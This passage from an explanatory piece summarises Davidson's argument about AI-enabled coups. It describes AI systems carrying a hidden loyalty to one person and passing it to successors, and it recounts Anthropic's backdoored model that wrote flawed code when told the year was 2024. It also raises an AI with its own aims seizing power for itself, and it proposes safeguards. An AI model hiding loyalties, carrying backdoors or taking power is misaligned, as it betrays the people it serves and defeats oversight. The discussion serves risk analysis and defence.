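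Davidson worries most about an AI system with a secret loyalty, which seems to serve everyone but favours one person when it matters. If such a system helped to develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, including ones that control military equipment. Researchers at Anthropic have shown a simple version of hidden behaviour by training a model to write secure code when its instructions indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when they indicated 2024. In April 2025, Davidson thought that existing models were not clever enough to hide a loyalty from thorough testing.

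Davidson and two colleagues set out the argument at length in Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*. One reader replied that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI completely, because the leader could not easily use people to monitor it. An AI with its own aims might therefore take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could still bring down the government, even if they failed to control the AI.

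Much depends on how companies organise the work they automate. Davidson suggests keeping people in charge of separate teams, so that no one person can direct the whole system. He also wants companies to publish their best analyses of the dangers, including those from their own staff. Governments need similar safeguards for the AI they buy. A military that automated its procurement to keep up with faster technology, as Davidson recommends, would have to make sure that every system it bought obeyed the lawful chain of command rather than the people who built it.
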